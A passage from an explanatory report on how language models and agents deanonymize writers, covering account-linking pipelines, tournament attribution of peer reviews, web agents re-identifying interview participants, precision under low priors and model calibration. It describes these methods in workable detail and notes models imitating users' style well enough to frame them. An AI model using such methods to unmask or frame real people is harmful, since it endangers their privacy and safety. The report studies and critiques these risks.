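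For the third, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and discarded a year of comments around the split, so that the halves wouldn't discuss the same current events. Each half had at least 100 comments. They then searched for the later halves of 5,000 users in a pool of 10,000. This resembles linking an abandoned account to its replacement.

The table shows recall at the thresholds where 90% or 99% of the named matches were correct. Reasoning effort is how much computation a model may use to think before it answers.

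| Experiment | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Netflix-style attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| | Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| | Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film forums | Search and reasoning, low effort | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| | Search and reasoning, high effort | 8.5% | 2.8% |
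| One-year gap | Netflix-style attack | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| | Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| | Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Extraction and search produce the first large increase in the number of users found. In the one-year-gap experiment, the Netflix-style attack, which compared only the lists of subreddits where each user had posted, found almost nobody. Embeddings of the extracted profiles found more than a third of users at 90% precision.

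Reasoning made the most difference on Hacker News, where it doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. Extra reasoning effort helped there only at 99% precision, which allows at most one wrong match in a hundred.

The tournament changes how the system ranks the model's picks by confidence, but not the picks themselves. It raised recall from 47.8% to 67.3% at 90% precision and nearly doubled it at 99%, because the system could accept correct picks it had previously withheld when it couldn't distinguish them from wrong ones. The 15-name shortlist limits recall to about 80%, so 67.3% is fairly close to the ceiling.

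The film results are far lower, and the most encouraging for people who keep an account to a single topic. Most of these users had only one or two films in common between the two halves of their data, and recall was much higher for users with many. By design, the model also had no jobs or cities to work with. Even so, the pipeline did better than a Netflix-style attack, which used the same extracted films, ratings and dates and found essentially nobody at 99% precision.

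All three experiments favour the attacker in some ways. Every query had a match in the pool, the Hacker News users had once linked their accounts openly, and the Reddit users had written both halves under one name. A reader of the team's blog post, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, objected that none of these people was trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous.

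The models may also have drawn on memorised training data, which probably includes Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers argue that memorisation alone wouldn't explain why extra reasoning improved the results. This only partly addresses the problem, because extra reasoning might also help a model use memorised data. The one-year-gap experiment is less vulnerable because the model that picked the matches was given short lists of traits, not the original posts.

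### Elimination rounds

That pipeline compares whole accounts. Someone trying to identify the author of an anonymous peer review may have only a large collection of single texts, none with a name or username. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for finding other texts by the same author in such a collection.

The method first uses embeddings to select the 2,000 texts most similar to the query. It then divides these at random into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two in each group that most resemble the query in style. The selected texts form new groups, and three rounds reduce the 2,000 texts to 400, then 80, then 16. Texts earn points for each round they pass, with later rounds worth more. The whole process runs five times with different random groups, so one bad judgement doesn't remove a text for good. The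 total points decide the final ranking.

This tournament compares candidates for a single query, and the winner is the best guess. The similarly named tournament in Lermen and colleagues' pipeline compares finished guesses about thousands of different people, and the result shows which guesses to trust.

Zhang and Zhang collected 147,367 anonymous reviews from three years of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers could not see who had written them, so nine volunteers submitted reviews of their own and reported whether the 20 texts returned included others they had written. Another review by the same volunteer appeared in the top five in 28% of the 25 test cases, and in the top 20 in 44%. Random selection would have had success rates of 0.03% and 0.13%.

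The method clearly beats chance, but its 28% success rate comes from only seven correct matches in 25 cases. Even if the cases were independent, which is doubtful with nine volunteers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. A correct match also only links two anonymous reviews and doesn't name the reviewer. It becomes dangerous if the reviewer has signed one of them or revealed their identity in it.

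The tests on public collections were larger. This table shows how often the top of the ranking included at least one other text by the same author.

| Collection | Texts | Authors | In top 5 | In top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 15,000 | 1,500 | 74% | 94% |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 8,700 | 174 | 74% | 88% |
| Machine-learning papers | 24,095 | 1,500 | 66% | 92% |

These tasks were easier because every author had at least nine other texts in the pool, and each Enron author had 49. Twenty emails picked at random would include one by the right person about 11% of the time. In the blog test, the top-five rate fell from 74% to 40% when the researchers replaced repeated elimination with a single round of groups.

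The method's main weakness is that it always returns 20 texts, even if the author wrote nothing else in the pool, so the investigator has to work out whether any of them is by the same author. A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was used for most of these results and was already old when Zhang and Zhang presented the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

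### Agents that search the web

All of these methods need a pool of candidates collected in advance, but an agent with web access does not. It reads a description of the person, runs searches, investigates possible names and checks them against the description.

Lermen and colleagues tested such an agent on 338 Hacker News users whose real names they knew. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but left in details such as universities and interests. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and named nobody for nearly all the rest. When it did give a name, it was right 90% of the time. The researchers warn that these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

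The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 people from academic forums correctly and 5 wrongly. It named 9 of 36 people from a software careers forum correctly and 1 wrongly, probably because many of them wrote about their field in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project. It is hard to tell from such tests why an agent succeeds, because the search engine contributes an unknown amount. Each test also gives only one precision figure and one recall figure, whereas an investigator can adjust the pipeline's threshold to raise one while lowering the other.

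Agents can also work on old data. In 2006 the internet company AOL released a large set of its users' search histories with the names removed. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of these histories, chosen because they contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of them, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could support with public records.

### The Anthropic interviews

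The people in the Hacker News test had made their names public, and the researchers hid those names for the test. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 offered a more realistic test. The 1,250 interviews were about how people use AI at work, and 125 of them were with scientists. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details, but its AI interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions often drew out more detail.

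Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 of the scientists' interviews that seemed to mention published work and had an agent search for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, but the agent had found earlier work by much the same team, so it might be possible to match the interview to the paper once it is published.

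Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the data down. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make the terms of consent clearer. But the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce interviews that their answers "won't be personally attributed" to them.

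Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists. Neither team disclosed any names, so outsiders can't tell whether the two teams identified the same six. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile.

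Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their matches are uncertain. They believe they identified nine people, 50% more than Li's six, but they had no list of true identities to check against, so both counts rest on human judgement. A careful reader can reject a match that contradicts the transcript, but would miss a wrong match that is consistent with it. The difference between the two counts means little because the numbers are so small and the matches can't be checked.

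Two later studies from Li's research group covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 with checkable evidence that pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) counted 43, or 3.4%, after several rounds of verification. In both studies, the agents could not identify the great majority of participants, at least with the tools and public information of the time.

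Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on the web pages of real people, so the correct identities were known. These people had all introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of them. Those rates would be lower for people with less about themselves online. For the six strongest set-ups that could search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

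Wen and Li also measured how much of this success came from recall. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people. The high-confidence answers of one of the three, Kimi K3, remained more than 93% precise, but it gave them for only 12.3% of the interviews, compared with 39.4% when it could search.

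## Is the writer given away by style or by subject matter?

People can give themselves away by how they write, what they write about, or facts they let slip about themselves. Kit, the invented cook in the previous section, might be recognisable because she never uses capital letters, discusses quail eggs in every recipe, or once mentioned a night shift at a hospital in Cardiff. Each clue calls for a different precaution, since software that rewrote her posts to hide her style would restore the capitals but keep the references to quail eggs and the hospital.

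Models often combine clues from style and subject matter. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of a signed peer review in *Nature Sustainability*, and Desai and colleagues reproduce part of its explanation. The reviewer mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's view of the Easterlin paradox (the puzzle that long-run economic growth doesn't seem to make countries happier), and used British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. According to the explanation, the point about economics left only a few specialists, and the language ruled out most of those. The two kinds of clue overlap, since British spelling is a habit of style that also hints at where somebody lives or studied.

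### Why researchers try to remove the topic

A program trained to tell a cricket reporter from a tax columnist will do very well by looking for "wicket" and "allowance". But it will learn nothing about how either person writes, and it will fail when the cricket reporter writes about tax. Authorship researchers therefore treat topic as a confound, something that can produce right answers for the wrong reason. Even in the *Federalist* dispute, where both candidates wrote about the same subject for the same readers, Mosteller and Wallace distrusted content words.

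An investigator has no reason to ignore subject matter. If only one suspect follows cricket, a text about cricket is evidence that this suspect wrote it. But subject matter usually points to a group, such as people with the same job or hobby, and the investigator may pick the wrong member. A false match between two pharmacists who keep quail would look convincing for the same reasons as a true one.

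Lermen and colleagues describe content as "the primary signal" in their method for identifying pseudonymous users. Their models can also note habits of style, such as never capitalising sentences, but a short profile preserves little of how a person writes. Such profiles were still enough to find two thirds of the users at 90% precision in the one-year-gap experiment.

Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) quotes the researchers' summary, which mentions where people live, what they do and what interests them, but not how they write. One reader asked in the comments whether the method, which is easy to mistake for stylometry, was really "automation of detective-style legwork". That is a fair description. The same reader suggested that people who already guard their personal details are probably safe from it. That may be true of matching by profile, but they may not be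 safe from a model that reads the original text and can use the style as well.

### Guessing the author from the topic

Even with the original text, a model could identify a research paper's author from associations between researchers and topics rather than from style. To test how much the subject matter reveals, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each of 34 of their recent language-processing papers, all of which the detector Pangram had classified as human-written.

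When the model had only keywords or an abstract, it had to name one senior and one early-career researcher working on the problem. The instructions stated that this was not a question about who wrote the paper. When it had the full text, it had to name the most likely senior and junior authors. Either name counted as correct if it belonged to any of the paper's authors.

| What the model read | Question | Papers with an author named |
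|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Knowing a paper's general area did little to help identify its authors, but knowing the exact research problem helped a great deal. Keywords only identify a field, where many people work, while an abstract may describe a problem that only a few groups are studying. For more than half of the papers, the model named an author while answering a different question.

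The remaining 23 percentage points are not necessarily due to style, because the full text also contains far more content than the abstract, including the methods, the data and the earlier work that the paper builds on. Its in-text citations can also include the authors' own names.

The comparison has other problems. Abstracts are in the authors' own words, so style may have contributed to the 53%. The question changed along with the text, and a model asked who works on a problem may name its leading figures even if it would guess that someone else wrote the paper. The sample is small, and the gap between 53% and 76% is only eight papers.

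A similar test on published peer reviews gave a more lopsided result. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly for 2.0% of 789 reviews when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and for 28.4% when it read the review itself. The review therefore gave the model information beyond whom an editor was likely to invite. But a review also reveals its writer's opinions and expertise, so this test doesn't isolate style either.

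An experiment would have to keep the content fixed and change the wording to isolate style. Desai and colleagues came closest when they had a model rewrite the texts in a less recognisable style. This lowered accuracy, but many writers were still identifiable.

### Self-citations

Reviewers sometimes cite their own papers, and this clue from content can make them easy to identify. Of the 1,559 published reviews that Desai and colleagues tested, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those included the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves but only 17% of the others. This table shows the same comparison for three other models, and the results for research papers.

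| Texts | Number | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a self-citation | 106 | 76.2% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reviews without one | 1,453 | 10.7% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Papers with a self-citation | 18 | 61.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Papers without one | 102 | 30.0% | 25.5% | 17.6% |

Self-citations are too rare to explain most of the successes. They account for about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers on the published reviews, although only 7% of the reviews contain one.

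The gap between reviews with and without self-citations also exaggerates the effect of the citation itself. Reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-written rarely contain self-citations and are hard to attribute anyway. Excluding the flagged reviews raises Argon's success rate on reviews with no self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%. Reviewers who have their own work to cite are probably also better known. A cleaner test would remove the citations from the same 106 reviews and repeat the attribution.

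The researchers did not run the topic and self-citation tests on the ICML 2020 reviews, because they would have needed to amend their ethics approval. It is therefore unclear how much of Fable 5.2's 55% success rate on these reviews depends on style.

### Do a model's stated reasons show how it found the answer?

Desai and colleagues asked each model to list its observations, support them with quotations and name the factor that decided its answer. They then used GPT-6.1 Sol to label what the explanations mentioned for 5,000 of the ICML reviews.

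Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned the reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work. It was right less often when its explanation mentioned the review's form and layout (a correlation of −0.36) or said that the writer was a researcher or an anonymous reviewer.

Desai and colleagues conclude that correct answers cite evidence from content. The explanations do cite it, but that doesn't prove that content produced the answers. A model that fails to recognise a writer still has to list its observations, and it can always list features that reviews share, such as their layout. These generic observations may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

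More basically, a model's explanation may not describe what determined its answer. The best evidence comes from a different task, in which models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. If the dates had been decisive, many verdicts should have changed. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas, about as many as when the models ran again without the change. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on who had the ideas, so the dates evidently influenced that model.

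The equivalent test for naming authors would be to change one clue, such as by giving the *Nature Sustainability* review American spelling, and see whether the model names someone else. Desai and colleagues instead report how consistent and factual the explanations were. Over repeated runs on the same text, a model cited nearly the same evidence each time, with agreement of 0.93 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its choice of which evidence was decisive was less consistent, with agreement of 0.73 to 0.79. A check using web search supported 95.9% of the claims about the outside world that it could assess.

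These results make the explanations more useful to a writer who wants to know which details look distinctive. But a model could give the same true but irrelevant reason every time, so the explanations are weak evidence of how much style matters relative to content.

### Giving a model measurements of style

Language models can also use measurements of style made by ordinary software. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a method called SALA (Stylometry-Assisted LLM Analysis). This study is separate from the elimination tournament in the previous section. They used GPT-4.1, an older model, and news articles by known authors from two large collections, one with more than 13,000 named writers.

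The system first extracts an article's topic, date and likely place of origin. It then searches for possible authors on the web or in a database of writers and their past articles. For each candidate, software measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of words, and the language model rates the tone and briefly describes the style. The model compares these results with those for the unsigned article and estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote both. Finally, it reports which features identified the author.

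In the first test, the investigator already suspected a particular journalist, who had written half of the test articles. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. With 500 past articles by the suspect, SALA scored 0.827. The same model scored 0.681 when it judged style without the measurements, and a comparison of general-purpose embeddings scored 0.5. SALA scored 0.674 with only ten past articles, and adding more beyond about 300 made little difference.

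When the model judged style from a handful of articles without measurements, it repeatedly concluded that two pieces of formal news prose differed sharply. Measurements gave it a firmer basis for its reasoning. The next table shows SALA's performance with only one kind of feature, for one suspect and for ten.

| Features | Examples | One suspect | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Word length, variety of words | 0.728 | 0.298 |
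| Sentence structure | Sentence length, punctuation | 0.620 | 0.308 |
| Readability | Ease-of-reading score | 0.545 | 0.120 |
| Tone | Positive or negative, fact or opinion | 0.579 | 0.089 |
| Description of style | Formal, casual, sarcastic | 0.654 | 0.094 |
| All features | | 0.827 | 0.363 |

With ten suspects, the model's description of the style became almost useless, probably because a phrase like "formal and factual" fits most reporters. Counts of words and punctuation remained more useful.

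The second test started without a suspect, so the system first had to find 20 possible authors for each article. When it searched the web, it included the right author for only 1.2% of articles. When it searched the database by keywords and embeddings, which mainly reflect what a text is about, it included the right author for 78.1%. SALA then ranked the right author first for 7.8% of all the articles, and for 12.5% of those where the right author was among the candidates. A random pick from 20 would succeed 5% of the time. Measured style therefore helped, but much less than the search for candidates, which relied mainly on subject matter.

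SALA probably understates what style can contribute, because its measurements are crude. It counts how many function words an article contains but not which ones, so it would miss the difference between Hamilton's and Madison's use of "upon". News editors also remove some of a reporter's habits of style. On the other hand, some of the features also reflect subject matter. A crime reporter's articles will tend to have a more negative tone than a food critic's, and the study did not require the suspect and the other writers to cover the same subjects.

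### When the same person changes subject

The best way to test how well style alone identifies writers is to follow them from one subject or genre to another. The 2012 blog study partly did this. When its software had to find a different blog by the same person, accuracy fell from about 20% to 12%, which is still thousands of times better than chance. The software ignored topic words, so a change in those words can't explain the drop. People seem to write somewhat differently in different places, so a change of setting weakens the evidence from style as well as from content.

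Overdorf and Greenstadt found an even larger drop in accuracy across platforms, but that drop reflects changes in format as well as subject, since people write tweets differently from blog posts.

Of the language-model tests, the closest to a change of genre are a handful of cases from 2026 in which Claude recognised the columnists Kelsey Piper and Megan McArdle from unpublished fiction. Some identifying traits evidently carry over between genres, at least for people who have published a lot, but Claude needed several times as much text as it did for Piper's draft column. Those traits may not be purely stylistic, since novelists also have favourite themes.

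Larger tests are difficult because few collections contain the same people writing in several genres. The older collections that Huang and colleagues list include one of emails, essays, blogs and chats by 21 people, and another of opinion pieces and book reviews by 13 *Guardian* writers. Huang and colleagues' own benchmark is much larger, but its main results don't separate shared style from shared subject matter. A general-purpose embedding model, not one built to recognise style, was best at finding texts by the same author, which may mean that subject matter helped it.

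### What a disguise leaves behind

Changing the style of a text changes little of its content, so it would barely affect Lermen and colleagues' method, which discards most of the wording in its first step. If Kit had a program rewrite every post in plain, neutral English, her profile would still describe a Tasmanian pharmacist in Cardiff who keeps quail. To break the link with her other account, she would have to leave out or change those facts, starting before anyone saved a copy of her posts.

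Removing the facts has limits too. A reviewer can easily delete a citation to their own work, but Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 still identifies who wrote 17% of reviews without such citations. Expertise is harder to hide because the review needs it to be useful. A whistleblower has a worse version of the same problem. She can reword every sentence of her account, but she still has to describe events that perhaps only four people witnessed.

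## How far can a named match be trusted?

Tests of authorship software measure how often it finds people whose identities the researchers already know. Anyone who wants to act on a match needs to know the probability that the name is right. These figures can differ greatly, because most tests include the true author among the candidates, and an accuser can't be sure that their own list does.

### The match prior

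Suppose a program compares an anonymous account with a pool of candidates. If the author is in the pool, the program can name the right person, name the wrong person or abstain. If the author is not in the pool, any name it gives is a false alarm. Lermen and colleagues combine these possibilities in a formula for precision, the share of named matches that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

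- π is the match prior, the probability, before any comparison, that the author is in the pool at all.
- T is the true-match rate, the share of authors in the pool whom the program names correctly. This is the same as recall.
- W is the wrong-match rate, the share of authors in the pool for whom it names somebody else.
- F is the false-alarm rate, the share of authors outside the pool for whom it names anybody.

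Researchers can measure T, W and F in a test, but π depends on the case. The next table gives results for a hypothetical program run on 100,000 anonymous accounts, with a true-match rate of 50%, a wrong-match rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Authors in the pool | Right names | Wrong names, author in pool | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 94% |
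| One in ten | 5,000 | 300 | 1,800 | 70% |
| One in a thousand | 50 | 3 | 1,998 | 2.4% |

The program performs equally well in every row. In the last row it names somebody for 2,051 accounts and is wrong about 2,001 of them, because there are few authors to find and many chances for a false alarm. Concluding from a 2% false-alarm rate that a match is 98% certain is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

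The formula limits what an accuser can conclude from some of the results in earlier sections. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, every profile had an account to find. The experiment did not measure how often the method picks an account for a LinkedIn member who has no Hacker News account, which must be true of nearly all members. The 90% figure therefore does not apply when an employer tries the method on an employee who may not have an account.

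Lermen and colleagues argue that false alarms, unlike recall, should be about as common in real attacks as in their tests. They see no reason why a careful attacker would guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about the ones they tested. That is plausible if the candidates are strangers drawn at random, but less so if they include people who resemble the author, such as colleagues in the same hospital pharmacy. It is also less plausible if the pool is far larger than the one in the test, since each extra candidate could be another lookalike.

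An investigator can raise the prior with evidence from outside the text. The *Sunday Times* had a tip about J. K. Rowling, which made even a weak stylistic result useful. But the outside evidence has to be independent of the match. If an investigator suspects a woman of being Kit, the invented cook, because she is a pharmacist in Cardiff, and a model then picks her for the same reason, the investigator has counted one clue twice.

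### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues do consider low priors, and their results surprisingly favor the attacker. In their one-year-gap experiment, they added about 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool and used the formula to calculate how the attack would perform as matches became rarer. They report that even if only one query in 10,000 has a match, the attack finds at least 9% of the identifiable users at 90% precision.

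To reach 90% precision when only one query in 10,000 has a match, the attack would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. Among a million queries, 100 would have a match, and the attack would name nine of those users correctly. At 90% precision, it could name only one user wrongly, so it would have to abstain on essentially all of the other 999,900 queries.

A test with 5,000 unmatched queries cannot measure a rate that low. Even if none of them produces a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, by the statistical "rule of three" (after n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n). At that rate, the million queries would produce about 600 false alarms along with the nine correct names, and precision would be 1.5%. A single false alarm among the 5,000 would have lowered the calculated precision to about 4%.

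The 9% result must therefore come from a threshold at which the researchers saw no false alarms. With F set to zero, π cancels out of the formula, and the calculated precision would be the same even if only one query in a billion had a match. This explains why recall levels off at around 9% instead of falling further, a trend the researchers call surprising.

The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, writing that the results vary a lot at low priors and that accurate estimates would require rerunning the attack many times, at a prohibitive cost. The text of their appendix derives the formula but gives no upper limit for the false-alarm rate. The calculation also leaves out the tournament, their strongest method, because its result for one user depends on the other users in the batch.

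They also found that similarity scores barely separated users who had a match from users who didn't, which makes the claim harder to accept. For about 450 users to be named correctly with no false alarms, those users would have to score higher than all 5,000 who had no match. The claim and this finding could both be true only if the scores separate the two groups far better at the very top of the ranking than elsewhere.

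At the upper limit of the false-alarm rate, 6 in 10,000, the attack could achieve 9% recall and 90% precision only if at least about one query in 18 had a match. To show that it could achieve the same recall and precision when only one query in 10,000 has a match, testers would need to run about three million unmatched queries without a false alarm.

### Stated confidence

A model that names authors from memory has no pool of candidates, but a similar problem arises because it may never have learned about the writer. Its stated confidence might help the user decide whether to trust the name. Desai and colleagues asked for a confidence level with every name. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. This table covers the stories, research papers, journal reviews and Reddit comments in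 their test.

| Model | Average stated confidence | All answers: right | Wrong names with at least 80% confidence, as a share of all answers | Share of answers with at least 25% confidence | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 0.3% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 3.1% | 28.7% | 52.8% |
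| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

The confidence Fable 5.2 reports is too low. It was only 27% confident in its correct answer about the *Nature Sustainability* reviewer, though it was 93% confident about Joyce Carol Oates. A 25% confidence threshold separates its correct answers from its wrong ones well. About four fifths of its correct names are above the threshold, and only about 7% of the names below it are correct.

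At the same threshold, the Gemini and GPT models are right only slightly more than half the time, and the threshold is nearly useless for DeepSeek. Even if DeepSeek had given every correct name with at least 80% confidence, about half of its answers at that level would still have been wrong. A model's stated confidence therefore means little until someone has checked how often its confident answers are right, and the result may not hold for the next version.

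Desai and colleagues conclude that a user can rely on the strongest model's confident answers and be right almost every time. That is too generous at the 25% confidence threshold, where somebody who acted on 100 of Fable 5.2's answers would accuse the wrong person about 13 times. A stricter threshold would presumably do better. Of Fable 5.2's roughly 3,100 answers at all confidence levels, only about nine (0.3%) were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. The error rate among just the answers at that level must be higher, because there are fewer of them.

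These figures also depend on whose texts are in the test, much as precision depends on the match prior. If the texts were by people who have published almost nothing, most of the correct confident answers would disappear, but some of the confident mistakes would remain. So a school trying to find out which parent wrote an anonymous complaint could not assume that a confident answer is 87% likely to be right.

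Repetition does not make an answer reliable either. Nearly a quarter of the names that Fable 5.2 gave in all five runs on the Reddit comments were wrong. The matching answers all come from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge, so they are not independent evidence.

### Wrong answers and famous names

Language models were already naming the wrong authors when they were much weaker. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) split the ten most popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, into 400-word chunks and asked three open models to name the author. The books, which included *Great Expectations*, were by well-known authors, but one of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, did badly on three of them, scoring as high as 0.87 on an index of false attribution that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 being the worst.

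Newer models are much more accurate, but their mistakes are probably not spread randomly across people. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models attribute quotations and measured fame by the number of Google search hits for a name. Every model was more accurate for more famous people, and the link was strongest in the best models.

That pattern could mean that models know more about famous people, but it could also mean that they give famous names too readily. A model that credited every witty remark to Oscar Wilde would be right about all of Wilde's own and wrong about everyone else's. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to count how often the model is wrong when it gives each name.

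Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell which company's AI had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the company behind each one. Fable 5.2 was right about 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were correct, because it also credited those two companies with many texts from smaller competitors. Some of the confusion may reflect real resemblance, since several of those competitors have reportedly trained their models on output from Claude or GPT. People also imitate famous writers, so models seem likely to credit those writers with their imitators' work too.

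The evidence for human authors is mostly anecdotal. For example, the chatbots that failed to recognise Kelsey Piper's unpublished column named two other well-known writers with many of the same readers. If this is typical, a prominent specialist is at particular risk of being blamed for an anonymous review written by a student or junior colleague who works on the same problems.

A preference for famous names can also produce errors that differ by race and sex. In an existing dataset that Berman and colleagues examined, 82% of the authors were White and 64% were male. White men, the most famous group, typically had more than three times as many search hits as Black women, the least famous. A simple comparison of accuracy between the groups would mix up the effects of fame and demographics, so the researchers built AttriBench, a test set that balances both.

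### Imitation and false trails

A match can also be wrong because someone deliberately imitated another person's style. A forger might need little information. In the experiment where Opus 5.5 imitated Reddit users, it worked from little more than a username, yet at least one imitation fooled the model itself for 45% of the accounts that it knew well and could identify from real comments.

The rate was much lower for accounts that met only one of those conditions. The model mistook its own imitation for the author's writing for 9 of the 219 accounts that it rated as familiar but could not identify, and for 5 of the 31 that it could identify but did not rate as familiar. So the people a model identifies most reliably are also the easiest to frame, at least when the same model writes the imitation and identifies the author. A match to one of these people is evidence that the text resembles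 their writing, but it cannot show whether they wrote it.

The study did not check whether the imitations would fool a different model, traditional stylometry or the target's friends, so it is unclear how far the danger extends beyond this test. A detector of AI-written text might expose a forgery, but many people now use AI to write, so a positive result would not clear the person whose style the text resembles. A forger with samples of the target's writing would probably do better than one with only a username.

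Methods that match profiles have a different weakness, which is that they rely on facts about the writer that anybody can fake. A person can falsely claim to live in Cardiff and keep quail. Lermen and colleagues didn't test any accounts designed to look like another person's, so the low rate of wrong matches that they hope will carry over to real attacks applies only to honest accounts.

### What courts and forensic linguists require

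When authorship is disputed, courts usually ask for more than a name and a percentage. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

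Judges may also limit what an expert can testify to. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI specialist point out similarities between the defendant's known writing and the disputed texts, but did not let him say that the defendant was the author.

Forensic scientists have their own reasons for not naming an author. In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells experts to consider at least two competing explanations and to report a likelihood ratio, the quantity that Mosteller and Wallace calculated for the *Federalist* papers. For the invented program at the start of this section, a correct match when the author is in the pool (50%) is 25 times as probable as a false alarm when the author is not (2%). The expert can testify to that ratio, but the court has to set the prior odds from the other evidence. If those odds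 are 1 to 999, the match raises them only to about 1 to 40.

Linguists also want comparison texts of the same kind as the disputed one, and a short list of suspects that comes from other evidence. In an English murder trial in 2008, the disputed texts were phone messages that the victim had supposedly sent after she disappeared. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared them with earlier messages by her and by the accused, and testified that the spellings and word choices fitted the accused better. The case had two plausible writers, phone messages from both, and other evidence against the accused, whom the jury convicted.

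An answer from a chatbot is much harder to test in this way. A court would need the error rate for texts and suspects like those in the case, which published benchmarks rarely supply. The model may give a different name when the question is repeated, and its developer may withdraw the model before the trial. Cross-examination would not help much either, since a model's explanation may not describe what produced the name.

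## How should the capability be measured?

A test of unmasking requires a list of the authors' true identities, which is not available for people who are hiding theirs. A researcher who thinks they have identified a pseudonymous blogger can confirm it only by asking the blogger, who has good reason to deny it, or by exposing them. Lermen and colleagues chose on ethical grounds not to test any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. Researchers instead use tasks whose answers they can check and hope that real unmasking is similar.

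### Four ways to get an answer key

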